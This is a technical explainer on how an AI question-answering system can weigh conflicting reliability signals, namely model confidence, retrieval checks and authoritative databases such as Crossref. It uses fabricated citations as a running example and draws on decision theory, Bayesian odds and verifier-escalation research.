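# Choosing between conflicting reliability signals: model confidence, retrieval checks and authoritative databases

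## The three signals and how they come to disagree

An AI system that answers factual questions often has more than one signal of whether its answer is right. The language model that wrote the answer can estimate its own reliability. A search can find documents that support the answer or count against it. For some questions, a responsible body keeps a database that contains the fact, such as a medicines register or a registry of publications. These signals usually agree. When they disagree, some rule has to determine what the system does. That rule is an arbitration policy, whether an engineer wrote it down or it follows from the order in which the software runs its checks.

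Suppose a researcher asks a model for a short literature summary, and it ends with a reference to a journal article that gives two authors, a plausible title, a real journal and a year. The system prompts the model for its confidence that the article exists, and the model outputs 90%. A web search then finds a page that lists the article. Finally, the system searches Crossref, where many scholarly publishers register titles, authors, dates and DOIs (digital object identifiers, permanent codes that lead to a publication online), and finds no record of the article.

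In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) investigated a non-existent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. The free version of ChatGPT answered that the paper existed and gave a web page as its source, but that page was from another journal and only cited the same non-existent paper. The paid version sometimes identified the fake, depending on the prompt.

### Model confidence

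Model confidence is any estimate, from the model itself, of how likely its answer is to be right. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 ways of computing it, sorted into three groups. The first group, token-level methods, relies on the way a language model writes. It produces text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Token-level methods combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, for instance by averaging them. In consistency-level methods, the model answers the same question several times, and confidence is the degree to which the answers agree. If eight runs out of ten name the same two authors for an article, confidence in those names is 80%. In self-verbalized methods, the model is asked to give its confidence as a number, which is how the 90% in the example was obtained.

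The choice among these confidence measures often depends on which outputs a system can access. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities. Systems that use those models are left with the stated percentage or repeated sampling, which requires running the model several times.

All of these numbers depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer when they measured its token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, though the answers and their accuracy were the same. Stated percentages have a different weakness. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters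 report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, if the prompt merely asks for a percentage. These models are small by current standards, and the figure may not hold for larger ones.

The meaning of the 90% in the example depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If the model gives 90% to each of 100 references and 90 of them exist, it is well calibrated at that level; if 60 exist, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

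A model can have zero calibration error even when its confidence scores don't help readers decide which references to distrust. This would happen if 70% of its references existed and it gave every one a confidence of 70%. Kim and Kang therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. The model in this example would have an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

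### Retrieval checks

A retrieval check is a search for documents followed by a judgement, usually by a model, of whether they support the answer. It can correct a confident mistake. In one case from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model acting as judge accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this well documented, but reversed its verdict after a web search returned Johnny Depp's name.

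Either step can fail, though. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims that peer reviewers make about papers, includes a manual inspection of 150 errors. In 54 of them, the search missed the supporting passage. In another 83, the search found the passage, but the verifier did not mark the claim as supported because a detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word. Better search would not have prevented those 83 errors. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the document collections were so small that a single search pass found complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, but some verdicts were still wrong. In *R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking system, the most common retrieval failure is returning a passage about a different entity with a similar name.

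In the running example, the search found a page with the article's title on it. The doubtful step is judging from that page whether the article exists. A page that lists an article is good evidence that somebody typed the reference, but much weaker evidence that the article exists. Tay complains that Google Scholar blurs this difference. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference in a bibliography to any document, it can still create an entry for the cited work, and that entry then collects citations like any other.

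### Database lookups

An authoritative record is an entry in a database whose maintainer is responsible for its accuracy. To find one, a system needs a query and a rule for deciding which record, if any, matches the query.

Queries can fail for mundane reasons. Crossref's *DOI error report*, which goes to publishers when a reader follows a DOI that doesn't resolve, lists the usual ones: a full stop after the DOI, a 1 in place of an l, or a 0 in place of an O. It also lists cases where the publisher printed a DOI but never registered it, so the article is real and the reader typed the DOI correctly.

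The matching rule is where most of the design choices sit. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, checked 17,443 references from four language models against Crossref and a second index, Semantic Scholar, and gave each candidate record a score:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement in year and v the similarity of the venue, each between 0 and 1. A reference that scores at least 0.85 counts as existing, one between 0.60 and 0.85 as unresolved, and anything lower as fabricated. If a model recalls a real article with the right title and authors but the wrong journal and a date that is off by two years, the reference scores 0.80 and counts as unresolved. If the date were off by only one year, the reference would get half credit for it, score 0.875 and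 count as existing.

No threshold removes the problem, because a strict rule misses true matches and a loose one creates false ones, as Crossref's *The myth of perfect metadata matching* explains. A loose rule can match an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and so appear to confirm it. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. Of the 71 real references, the best checker wrongly flagged 20 and the worst 53. Badalova and Mayr attributed the errors to faulty extraction of references from PDF files, incomplete metadata and gaps in database coverage.

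A database record can be false even when the match to it is perfect. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) documents "sneaked" references, which appear in a publication's registered metadata but not in the publication itself. One co-author, Dominika Tkaczyk, works at Crossref.

### Contradiction and silence

A source can contradict an answer by giving a different one, or it can return nothing on the question. Crossref would contradict the reference in the example if the reference carried a DOI and Crossref's record under that DOI was for a different article by different people. Crossref actually returned nothing on the reference, which is weaker evidence than a contradiction.

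Published checkers do not always distinguish the two. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies a citation as fake if no entry for it exists or if an entry exists but one of its main fields does not match. Zhao and colleagues count a reference with no candidate record as fabricated. The workflow in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), meant for teachers who mark dissertations, flags a reference at once if its DOI does not resolve or no record turns up. Such a flag is a reasonable prompt for a closer look, but treating it as a verdict assumes that the databases are complete.

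How strongly an empty search result suggests that a work does not exist depends on whether the database would have held a record of it. The result is strong evidence for a recent article in a journal that registers everything it publishes, but almost no evidence for a government report from the 1970s. A DOI missing from Crossref may also be registered with one of the other DOI agencies. Some strings look like DOIs but are not registered with any agency, and Crossref's *DOI-like strings and fake DOIs* advises publishers against using them because they are hard to keep private. Manual checks can also be inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of their unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but could not resolve the other 15.

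An empty database result also has to be read against the base rate, which is how often a source, or an answer of a given kind, is right in the setting where the system is used. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 38% of the references Claude Sonnet wrote from memory matched an existing work, and 12% did when the prompt restricted it to recent publication years. By contrast, Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate that 0.39% of references in preprints posted to arXiv in 2025 were hallucinated. An empty result from the same database should therefore alarm a reader far more when the model wrote the reference from memory than when the reference appears in a preprint. These figures don't transfer to a system that searches before it writes, so its operator would have to measure that system's base rate.

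### Where conflicts come from

Many conflicts arise because information goes out of date. A model's training data end at some date, so its answers miss later changes. But databases and documents age too, so they are not always more current than the model. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search on vitamin D that returns both a 2010 guideline of 400 IU a day and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800 IU.

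Other conflicts are only apparent because the two sources describe different versions of a paper. A model may give the year of a preprint while the registry gives the year of the journal version. Both years are correct, so a system that rejects either one makes a mistake. Wrong matches also create apparent conflicts, because the record belongs to another article.

Copied errors are harder to spot. Some papers that cite Tay's non-existent article are dated 2019 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Tay suspects human carelessness, with one author copying a garbled reference from another, but the citing journals are so poor that the dates may be false. Whatever the origin, each copy adds another page that later searches can find.

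When two signals conflict, both can be wrong. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) compares models' answers to test questions from memory with their answers using external tools such as calculators and search. For GPT-4o, by now an old model, the two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. That 14.1% consists of 7.2% where the tool was right, 2.7% where memory was right and 4.2% where neither was. So in about three conflicts out of ten, choosing between the two answers could not have produced the right one.

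### What "authoritative" means

People call a source authoritative in three senses, and a system that confuses them will make mistakes. One sense is that the source is usually accurate, which one can test by checking how often it is right. Wang and colleagues use "authority" in roughly this way, as one of several credibility scores that a model assigns to a document.

"Authoritative" can also mean that a source is legally decisive. In many countries an entry in the land register settles who owns a house, and a medicines register settles whether a company may sell a drug. Such an entry can have legal effect even when it contains a mistake.

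"Authoritative" can also mean that a source is entitled to give the system instructions. The company that deploys a model may tell it to cite only works in Crossref, and the model should comply, but that instruction is not evidence about whether any particular article exists. Even a highly accurate web page is not entitled to instruct the model.

Crossref is authoritative in the first sense, within the limits of what publishers deposit, but its records do not legally determine whether an article exists. Cheng and colleagues call tools authoritative in yet another sense, because the model has to accept their output as it stands. That describes how the software is built and gives no reason to believe the output.

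### Actions and policies

The system could accept the doubtful reference and print it, or withhold it by leaving the item out or giving no answer at all. It could correct the reference if the registry holds a near match that the model evidently meant, but not if the registry returns nothing. It could show the conflict by printing the reference with a note that Crossref has no record of it. It could also gather more evidence, say from the journal's own table of contents, or escalate the case to a human reviewer before anyone uses the answer.

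Arbitration policies choose among these actions and come in four families. A fixed ranking always follows the same source when sources conflict. The dissertation workflow ranks the databases first, so it would flag the reference. ConflictRAG defers to retrieved documents when a model's answer from them disagrees with its answer from memory. A system that similarly ranked the web page above the registry would print the reference.

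A vote counts the signals equally, so in the example the result is two to one that the article is real, even if the web page only copies someone's mistake.

Weighting by reliability gives more weight to signals that have been more reliable, but setting the weights is difficult. Wang and colleagues rank conflicting documents on five criteria, including authority and recency, and give more weight to criteria whose scores differ more between documents. However, a criterion's scores can differ sharply without tracking which document is true. Weights based on each source's record of right and wrong answers would better reflect reliability, though someone has to collect that record first.

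The remaining family escalates on any disagreement. Badalova and Mayr make a similar recommendation, that a person should check by hand every reference a tool reports as not found or mismatched. In their own test, RefChecker, the tool that missed only one of the 33 problematic references, flagged 68 of the 104 references, so the reviewer would have had to look up about two thirds of the list.

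## Decision theory: when to accept, withhold or ask for review

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, splits the problem into two steps. The system first estimates the probability that the reference is real, given all the signals, then takes the action with the lowest expected loss at that probability. By contrast, escalating every disagreement can send most of a reference list to a person, and a vote or a fixed ranking doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

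### Combining the signals

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a reference is real after some evidence E has come in:

P(real | E) = P(E | real) × P(real) / P(E)

The same formula holds for "fabricated". Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the rule in odds form:

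posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | real) / P(E | fabricated)

The prior odds come from the base rate. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the evidence appears for real references than for fabricated ones. The system can multiply the ratios for several signals if the signals are independent given the truth. For example, among real references, a web match must be equally common whether the model's confidence is high or low, and the same must hold among fabricated ones. Copied errors break this condition (see the next section).

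In the running example, the model is confident, a web page lists the article and Crossref has no record of it. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose 80% of the model's references are real, and the signals appear at these rates:

| Signal | Real references | Fabricated references | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High model confidence | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Web page lists the article | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
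| No record in Crossref | 8% | 97% | 0.082 |

The posterior odds are 4 × 1.5 × 9.5 × 0.082, or about 4.7 to 1, which is a probability of 82%. The model's stated 90% counts only as a signal, not as a probability, and the signal is weak because the model is also confident about 60% of the references it makes up.

The three ratios multiply to about 1.18, so the signals almost cancel and the result stays close to the prior. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which confidence adds 0.41, the web page adds 2.25 and the empty registry search subtracts 2.50. Bayes' rule therefore works as a weighted vote, with each signal weighted by how well it separates real references from fabricated ones.

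How much an empty registry search should count depends mostly on the registry's coverage. If Crossref lacked only 1% of real references, an empty search would lower the probability that the reference is real to 37%. If it lacked 80% of them, as it might for old government reports, the probability would be 98%.

### From probability to action

An 82% chance that the article exists does not settle what to do, because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose accepting a fabricated reference costs 20, dropping a real one costs 1, and a review costs 0.5 and always finds the truth. (Real reviewers make mistakes, which a later section covers.) If p is the probability that the reference is real, the expected costs are:

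- accept: 20 × (1 − p)
- withhold: p
- review: 0.5

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when p is above 97.5%, withholding when p is below 50%, and review in between. At 82%, the expected loss is 3.5 for accepting, 0.82 for withholding and 0.5 for review, so the system should send the reference to a person. If no reviewer is available, it should withhold the reference, because accepting has a lower expected loss than withholding only when p is above 95.2%.

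The same three signals can justify any of the three actions. Each row below changes one number in the example:

| Change | Probability real | Accept | Withhold | Review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | Review |
| A fabricated reference costs 2 | 82% | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.5 | Accept |
| A review costs 0.9 | 82% | 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.9 | Withhold |
| Prior of 38% | 42% | 11.6 | 0.42 | 0.5 | Withhold |
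| Prior of 99.61% | 99.7% | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.5 | Accept |

The two priors are the previous section's figures for references that Claude Sonnet wrote from memory and for references in 2025 preprints. With the original costs, review is the best action for any prior between 46% and 97%.

### Chow's rule and the value of another check

These thresholds are a case of Chow's reject rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for machines that classify patterns. Chow (1957) had already assigned weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, where the machine declines to classify an item, in work on character recognition. In the simplest version, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, and the machine should classify an item only if its most likely class has a probability above 1 − c.

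*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the version of the rule for unequal costs. Let A be the cost of accepting a fabricated reference, D the cost of dropping a real one and r the cost of review. The system should accept a reference if the probability that it is real is above 1 − r/A, withhold it if the probability is below r/D, and ask for review in between. If r is more than AD/(A + D), which is 0.95 in the example, review is never the best action, however uncertain the system is.

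Researchers who test language models use the same rule without a reviewer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the probability of being right exceeds t. A penalty of 20 points gives a t of 95.2%, which is the example's threshold without a reviewer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent score and notes that it gives the model an incentive to abstain but does not ensure that the model can estimate its probability of success accurately.

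Models may also apply a stated threshold badly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B gave its own confidence too little weight relative to the threshold in its instructions, so a one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. An operator who has a usable probability is therefore better off comparing it with the threshold in ordinary code.

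The system can also gather more evidence before it acts. The value of information is the expected cost of the best action without the new evidence, minus the expected cost of the best action with it. Without a reviewer, the best action in the example is to withhold the reference, at an expected cost of 0.82. A perfect review would reduce that to zero, so the review is worth 0.82, which is more than its cost of 0.5.

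A cheaper check may be a better choice. Suppose a search of the journal's own table of contents finds 95% of real articles and wrongly matches 1% of fabricated ones. A hit would raise the probability that the article is real to 99.8%, and the system would accept. A miss would lower it to 19%, and the system would withhold. The remaining mistakes have an expected cost of about 0.08, compared with 0.5 for going straight to review. The system should therefore search the table of contents first if the search costs less than 0.42.

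A check is useless if it can't change the decision, even if it changes the probability. Suppose the system asked the model for its confidence a second time and the new reading was independent of the old one. High confidence would raise the probability from 82% to 88%, and low confidence would reduce it to 54%. Both are still in the review zone, so the system would ask for review either way.

### When a cheap check is enough

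*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with a weak verifier, which is unreliable but takes few resources, and a strong verifier, which is reliable but takes more. The weak verifier, such as a second model that rates solutions, gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. Based on w, the system accepts the answer, rejects it (which corresponds to withholding it) or calls the strong verifier. The strong verifier, such as a person or a program that runs a test, labels the answer right or wrong.

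The aim is to minimise the share of answers that the system sends to the strong verifier, plus a penalty λ₁ times the share of wrong answers it accepts unchecked, plus a penalty λ₂ times the share of right answers it rejects unchecked.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that if w is calibrated, some optimal policy has two thresholds. The proof compares the cost of each action at a given score, counted in strong checks:

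- calling the strong verifier costs 1
- accepting costs a × (1 − w), because a calibrated score of w means the answer is wrong with probability 1 − w
- rejecting costs b × w, because the answer is right with probability w

Here a is λ₁ divided by the overall share of wrong answers, and b is λ₂ divided by the overall share of right ones. As w rises, the loss from accepting falls linearly, the loss from rejecting rises linearly, and the loss from a strong check stays constant. Rejecting gives the smallest loss below 1/b, accepting does above 1 − 1/a, and the strong check does in between. If 1/b is larger than 1 − 1/a, the strong check is never the best option. In the running example, a is 40 and b is 2, because accepting a fabricated reference is as bad as doing 40 reviews and dropping a real one is as bad as doing two. The thresholds are again 50% and 97.5%.

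Calibration alone does not make a weak verifier useful. Like the model in the previous section that gave every reference 70%, a calibrated verifier may fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing property sharpness, meaning that scores often come close to 0 or 1. They show that the average cost of the best policy is

V = E[min{1, a(1 − W), bW}]

where W is the score of a randomly chosen answer and E is the average over answers. Take the costs of the example and a verifier that gives every reference 80%. The smallest of the three costs is always 1, so every reference goes to review. Now take a calibrated verifier that gives 99% to about four fifths of the references and 5% to the rest, which still averages 80%. The system never needs a review, and the average cost falls to 0.34. What counts as sharp depends on the costs, though. A score of 95% looks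 decisive, but in the example it still leads to review.

The theorem requires a calibrated score, which few systems have. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that doesn't require one. The operator sets a target α for the share of wrong answers that the system accepts and a target β for the share of right answers that it rejects. The algorithm starts with a guess at both thresholds and adjusts them as strong verdicts come in.

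When the strong verifier finds that an answer is wrong, the acceptance threshold changes. If the answer scored above the threshold, the system would normally have accepted it, so the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q. Otherwise, the threshold falls by ηα/q. Here η sets the step size and q is the probability that the algorithm would check that answer. The rises and falls balance when a share α of wrong answers scores above the threshold. Dividing by q corrects for uneven checking, because an answer with a 5% chance of a strong check represents 20 similar ones. The rejection threshold moves in the same way, using right answers and β.

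The algorithm also sends the strong verifier a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject. Without that sample, a system whose weak verifier gave everything a high score would accept everything and never detect its mistakes. An operator who sends reviewers only the cases where the signals visibly disagree has the same problem, because nobody checks the cases where all the signals agree and are wrong.

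Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin, whatever the questions, the model or the weak verifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the margin for accepted errors is at most

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 log(4/δ)/(Nq)) + log(4/δ)/(3Nq)

where N is the number of wrong answers so far and q is now the smallest random checking rate. The margin can be large. With η at 0.05, a checking rate of 10% and δ at 5%, it is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. A system with a low error rate would have to process a great many questions before the guarantee meant much.

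In the tests, the error rates stayed much closer to their targets than the guarantee requires. GPT-4o-mini attempted competition mathematics problems and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, with DeepSeek-Chat as the weak verifier. With both targets at 5%, the final error rates on three difficulty levels of mathematics were between 4.3% and 5.3%. On Sudoku, using the strong check on every move gave 44.2% accuracy with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm, with both targets at 1%, reached 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, and using only the weak verifier gave 33.6%.

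The savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8. Much of the difference is due to sharpness, the average distance of the weak scores from 0.5, which was 0.467 on the easiest problems and 0.358 on the hardest. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped much more on the hardest problems.

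These models are old by current standards, and the strong verifiers had the correct answers, which a human reviewer of a doubtful reference would not have. The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases, so a system could meet its target while accepting most fabricated government reports, if those were a small part of its work. α limits the share of fabricated references that are accepted, not the share of accepted references that are fabricated. With α at 5%, accepted fabrications could make up 1% of all references when 20% are fabricated, and 3.1% when 62% are.

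### The case against fixed rankings

Many systems skip these estimates and always follow the same source. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no such fixed rule can be best in every deployment. Their setting has two sources, retrieved documents and the model's memory. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and a withheld answer scores 0. Let π be the fraction of the documents' answers that are right. A fixed rule is one that does not depend on π.

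The proof starts by sorting the questions into those where the documents are right and those where they are wrong. A fixed rule has some average score on each group, and its overall score is

π × (score when the documents are right) + (1 − π) × (score when they are wrong)

If the two group scores are the same in every deployment, this is a straight line in π.

The best attainable score is what an operator who knows π can get by choosing the best rule for it. As π varies, this score forms a convex curve, one that never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. To see why, take two deployments and a third whose π is halfway between theirs. Every rule's score is a straight line in π, so its score in the third deployment is the average of its scores in the first two. Each of those scores is at most the best attainable in its deployment, so the best score in the third is at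 most the average of the best scores in the first two. The same reasoning works for any other mixture. The line of a fixed rule can touch this curve but never rise above it, and a rule that is best for one value of π but not for another scores below the curve at the second value.

A small invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model's memory is right on 60% of questions, whether or not the documents are right, and two wrong answers never coincide. The system prints the answer when its sources agree and follows one of these rules when they differ:

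| Rule when the sources differ | Documents right on 20% | On 50% | On 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the documents | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Follow the model's memory | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Withhold the answer | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

In this example, following the model's memory is best when the documents are right on fewer than 33% of questions, following the documents is best above 71%, and withholding is best in between. An operator who knew that the documents were right at least 71% of the time could therefore use a fixed ranking that always favors them and lose nothing. A fixed ranking is harmful when nobody has checked how often the documents are right, or when the same product runs in settings where that rate differs.

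The size of a disagreement between sources can't replace π, because it doesn't show which source is right. If the registry dates an article to 2019 and the model dates it to 2021, the gap is two years whichever is correct. The same limit applies to the measure used in AdaCAD, a method for generating text from retrieved documents. AdaCAD compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents, and gives the documents more weight the more the two sets differ. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, so swapping the two sets leaves the value unchanged.

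In odds form, the question is how likely the documents are to be right compared with the model:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(gap | documents right) / P(gap | model right)

If each gap size is as common in one kind of conflict as in the other, the fraction is 1 and the gap leaves the odds unchanged. Pham Van and Tran prove that no rule based on the gap can then beat the best of three fixed rules: always follow the documents, always follow the model, or always withhold. A large gap is still good evidence that a conflict exists.

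Symmetry alone does not guarantee the condition. If a model's probabilities are sharper when it is right than when it is wrong, the typical size of the gap could differ between the two kinds of conflict. Pham Van and Tran checked this for AdaCAD in experiments described in a later section. They did not check weights based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Their proof does not cover these weights either, because the weights are not symmetric.

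The straight-line argument assumes label shift, meaning that deployments differ only in π. Wrong documents must look the same in every deployment and mislead the model equally often. This assumption would fail if one deployment's wrong documents were outdated guidelines and another's were pages written to deceive. A rule's two group scores would then differ between deployments, and its results would no longer fall on a single line.

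The correction that Pham Van and Tran use to move a system to a new setting also assumes label shift. They multiply the odds of each answer that comes from the documents by the new prior odds divided by the old ones. If a system learned its probabilities where documents were right 25% of the time and now works where they are right 80% of the time, the factor is 12, and a probability of 50% becomes 92%. Without label shift, a higher π still raises the probability of every such answer, but the result may be far off. In one of their tests on unfamiliar documents, the component that chose the answers assigned an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

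The running example also assumes label shift, because the table of actions changed the prior but kept the likelihood ratios. If made-up references had already spread through other papers' bibliographies, a web match might appear for 60% of them instead of 10%. The probability would then be 44%, and the system should withhold the reference.

### If nobody knows the probabilities

One objection is that a real system has none of these numbers. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises it against Chow's rule, which is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, and calls such knowledge impossible in practice. Hu also grants that complete knowledge of the distributions may never exist in real problems, and adds that the cost of declining to decide is generally unknown. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*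 (2000), errors in the estimated probabilities make Chow's rule suboptimal, and using a separate threshold for each class works better.

Operators can estimate the rates from a labelled sample. If Crossref lacks 16 of 200 real references in the sample, or 8%, the true rate is probably between 5% and 13%. The probability for the doubtful reference is then between 75% and 88%, and review is the best action throughout that range.

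High thresholds are harder to verify. To show with 95% confidence that more than 97.5% of accepted references are real, a reviewer must check 119 of them at random and find no errors. Labels can also be hard to get for the references most needed to train an arbitration policy, such as those that Zhao and colleagues could not settle by hand. A sample goes out of date when the model, the search engine or the users' questions change.

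Exact values are often unnecessary. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of a threshold the probability is on. If the threshold is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. In the running example, if the other numbers hold, review is the best action as long as Crossref lacks between 1.7% and 66% of real references.

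However, changing one number at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. The reference would still go to review if the prior were 60% instead of 80%, or if web matches appeared for 20% of fabricated references instead of 10%. If both changed, the probability would be 47% and the best action would be to withhold. A sensitivity check should therefore change several numbers at once, especially those that the same mistake would affect.

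An operator who trusts none of the estimates can use a worst-case rule and choose the action whose highest expected cost is lowest. If the probability could be anywhere between 45% and 99%, accepting could cost up to 11 and withholding up to 0.99, while review always costs 0.5. Under this rule, the operator would send this reference and almost every other doubtful one for review, which helps only if there are enough reviewers. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* addresses that constraint by searching for thresholds that keep the share of undecided cases within set limits. Selective Strong Verification limits the two error rates instead. Neither method needs calibrated probabilities, but someone still has to make a judgement about costs to choose the limits.

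The objection also applies to the simple rules people might use instead. An operator who accepts the doubtful reference because two of the three signals favour it is still implicitly judging how likely the reference is to be real and how bad each outcome would be. At 82%, with review at 0.5, accepting makes sense only if a fabricated reference is less than about 2.9 times as bad as a dropped real one. A rule that always follows the registry would withhold the reference. With review still at 0.5, withholding makes sense only if the probability that the article exists is below 50%.

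## Why agreement between signals can mislead

The odds calculation in the previous section multiplied the signals as if they were independent. In the running example they may not be, because whoever wrote the web page may have copied the reference from another AI-written text. If such copying raised the share of fabricated references with a web match from 10% to 60%, the system should withhold the reference instead of sending it to review.

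A second web page can do more damage. Suppose the 10% figure is right after all and the search finds another page that lists the article. If the system multiplies the odds by 9.5 again, the probability rises from 82% to 97.8%, and the system accepts the reference without review. But if the second page was copied from the first, it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 82%. The correct multiplier is how much more often a second page turns up for real references than for fabricated ones, counting only references that already have one page.

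### Majority votes and common causes

Suppose three independent signals are each wrong about 10% of references. The majority is wrong when exactly two signals are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%) or when all three are (0.1³, or 0.1%), for a total of 2.8%.

Now suppose that about half of each signal's failures have a common cause, such as a widely copied fake reference, that makes all three signals wrong together. This happens 5% of the time, and otherwise each signal has its own 5% chance of error. Each signal is still wrong about 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 5.7% of the time. Adding two more signals of the same kind would lower that only to 5.1%, whereas a majority of five independent signals would be wrong 0.9% of the time.

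The common cause of error affects unanimous verdicts most. When three independent signals agree, they are wrong 0.14% of the time. With the common cause, a unanimous verdict is wrong 5.8% of the time and a two-to-one majority is wrong 5.0% of the time. The unanimous verdict is slightly less reliable in this example because, if one signal disagrees, the shared fault has not occurred.

Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause the beta factor, β. If a component fails with probability Q, they assign βQ to a fault that disables every redundant copy at once and (1 − β)Q to faults in that copy alone. When Q is small, a two-out-of-three vote fails with a probability of roughly

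βQ + 3(1 − β)²Q²

As the components improve, the second term shrinks much faster than the first. If each component fails once in 1,000 uses, a vote among independent components fails about 3 times in a million. With a β of 10%, it fails about 102 times in a million, almost always because of the shared fault. The model is crude because a fault may disable only two of the three copies, as when two of an aircraft's three sensors freeze. The operator also has to estimate β from past failures.

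Voting can also be less accurate than following the best source alone, even when the sources are independent. If one source is right 99% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 95.7% of the time.

The solution is to weight each vote by its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the source's accuracy. The best source gets a weight of 4.60 and the others get 1.39 each, so the two weaker sources together cannot outvote it, though four sources with 80% accuracy could. These weights follow from Bayes' rule if the sources are independent, each is equally accurate on real and fabricated references, and the sum includes the prior odds. If four sources copied the same page, they should share a single weight of 1.39.

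### Independently written programs

Engineers have tried to get independent signals by having different people do the same work. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

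Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the specification of a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the output with that of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

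Of the 27 programs that Knight and Leveson tested, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so habits shared by students at the same university can't fully explain them.

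About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student overlooked a possible arrangement when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. But a shared mistake did not always produce shared failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong at limited precision. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail.

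Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or testing may catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and miss the ones that many programmers make. If the second explanation is right, improving each signal separately could leave a system whose remaining errors are mostly shared.

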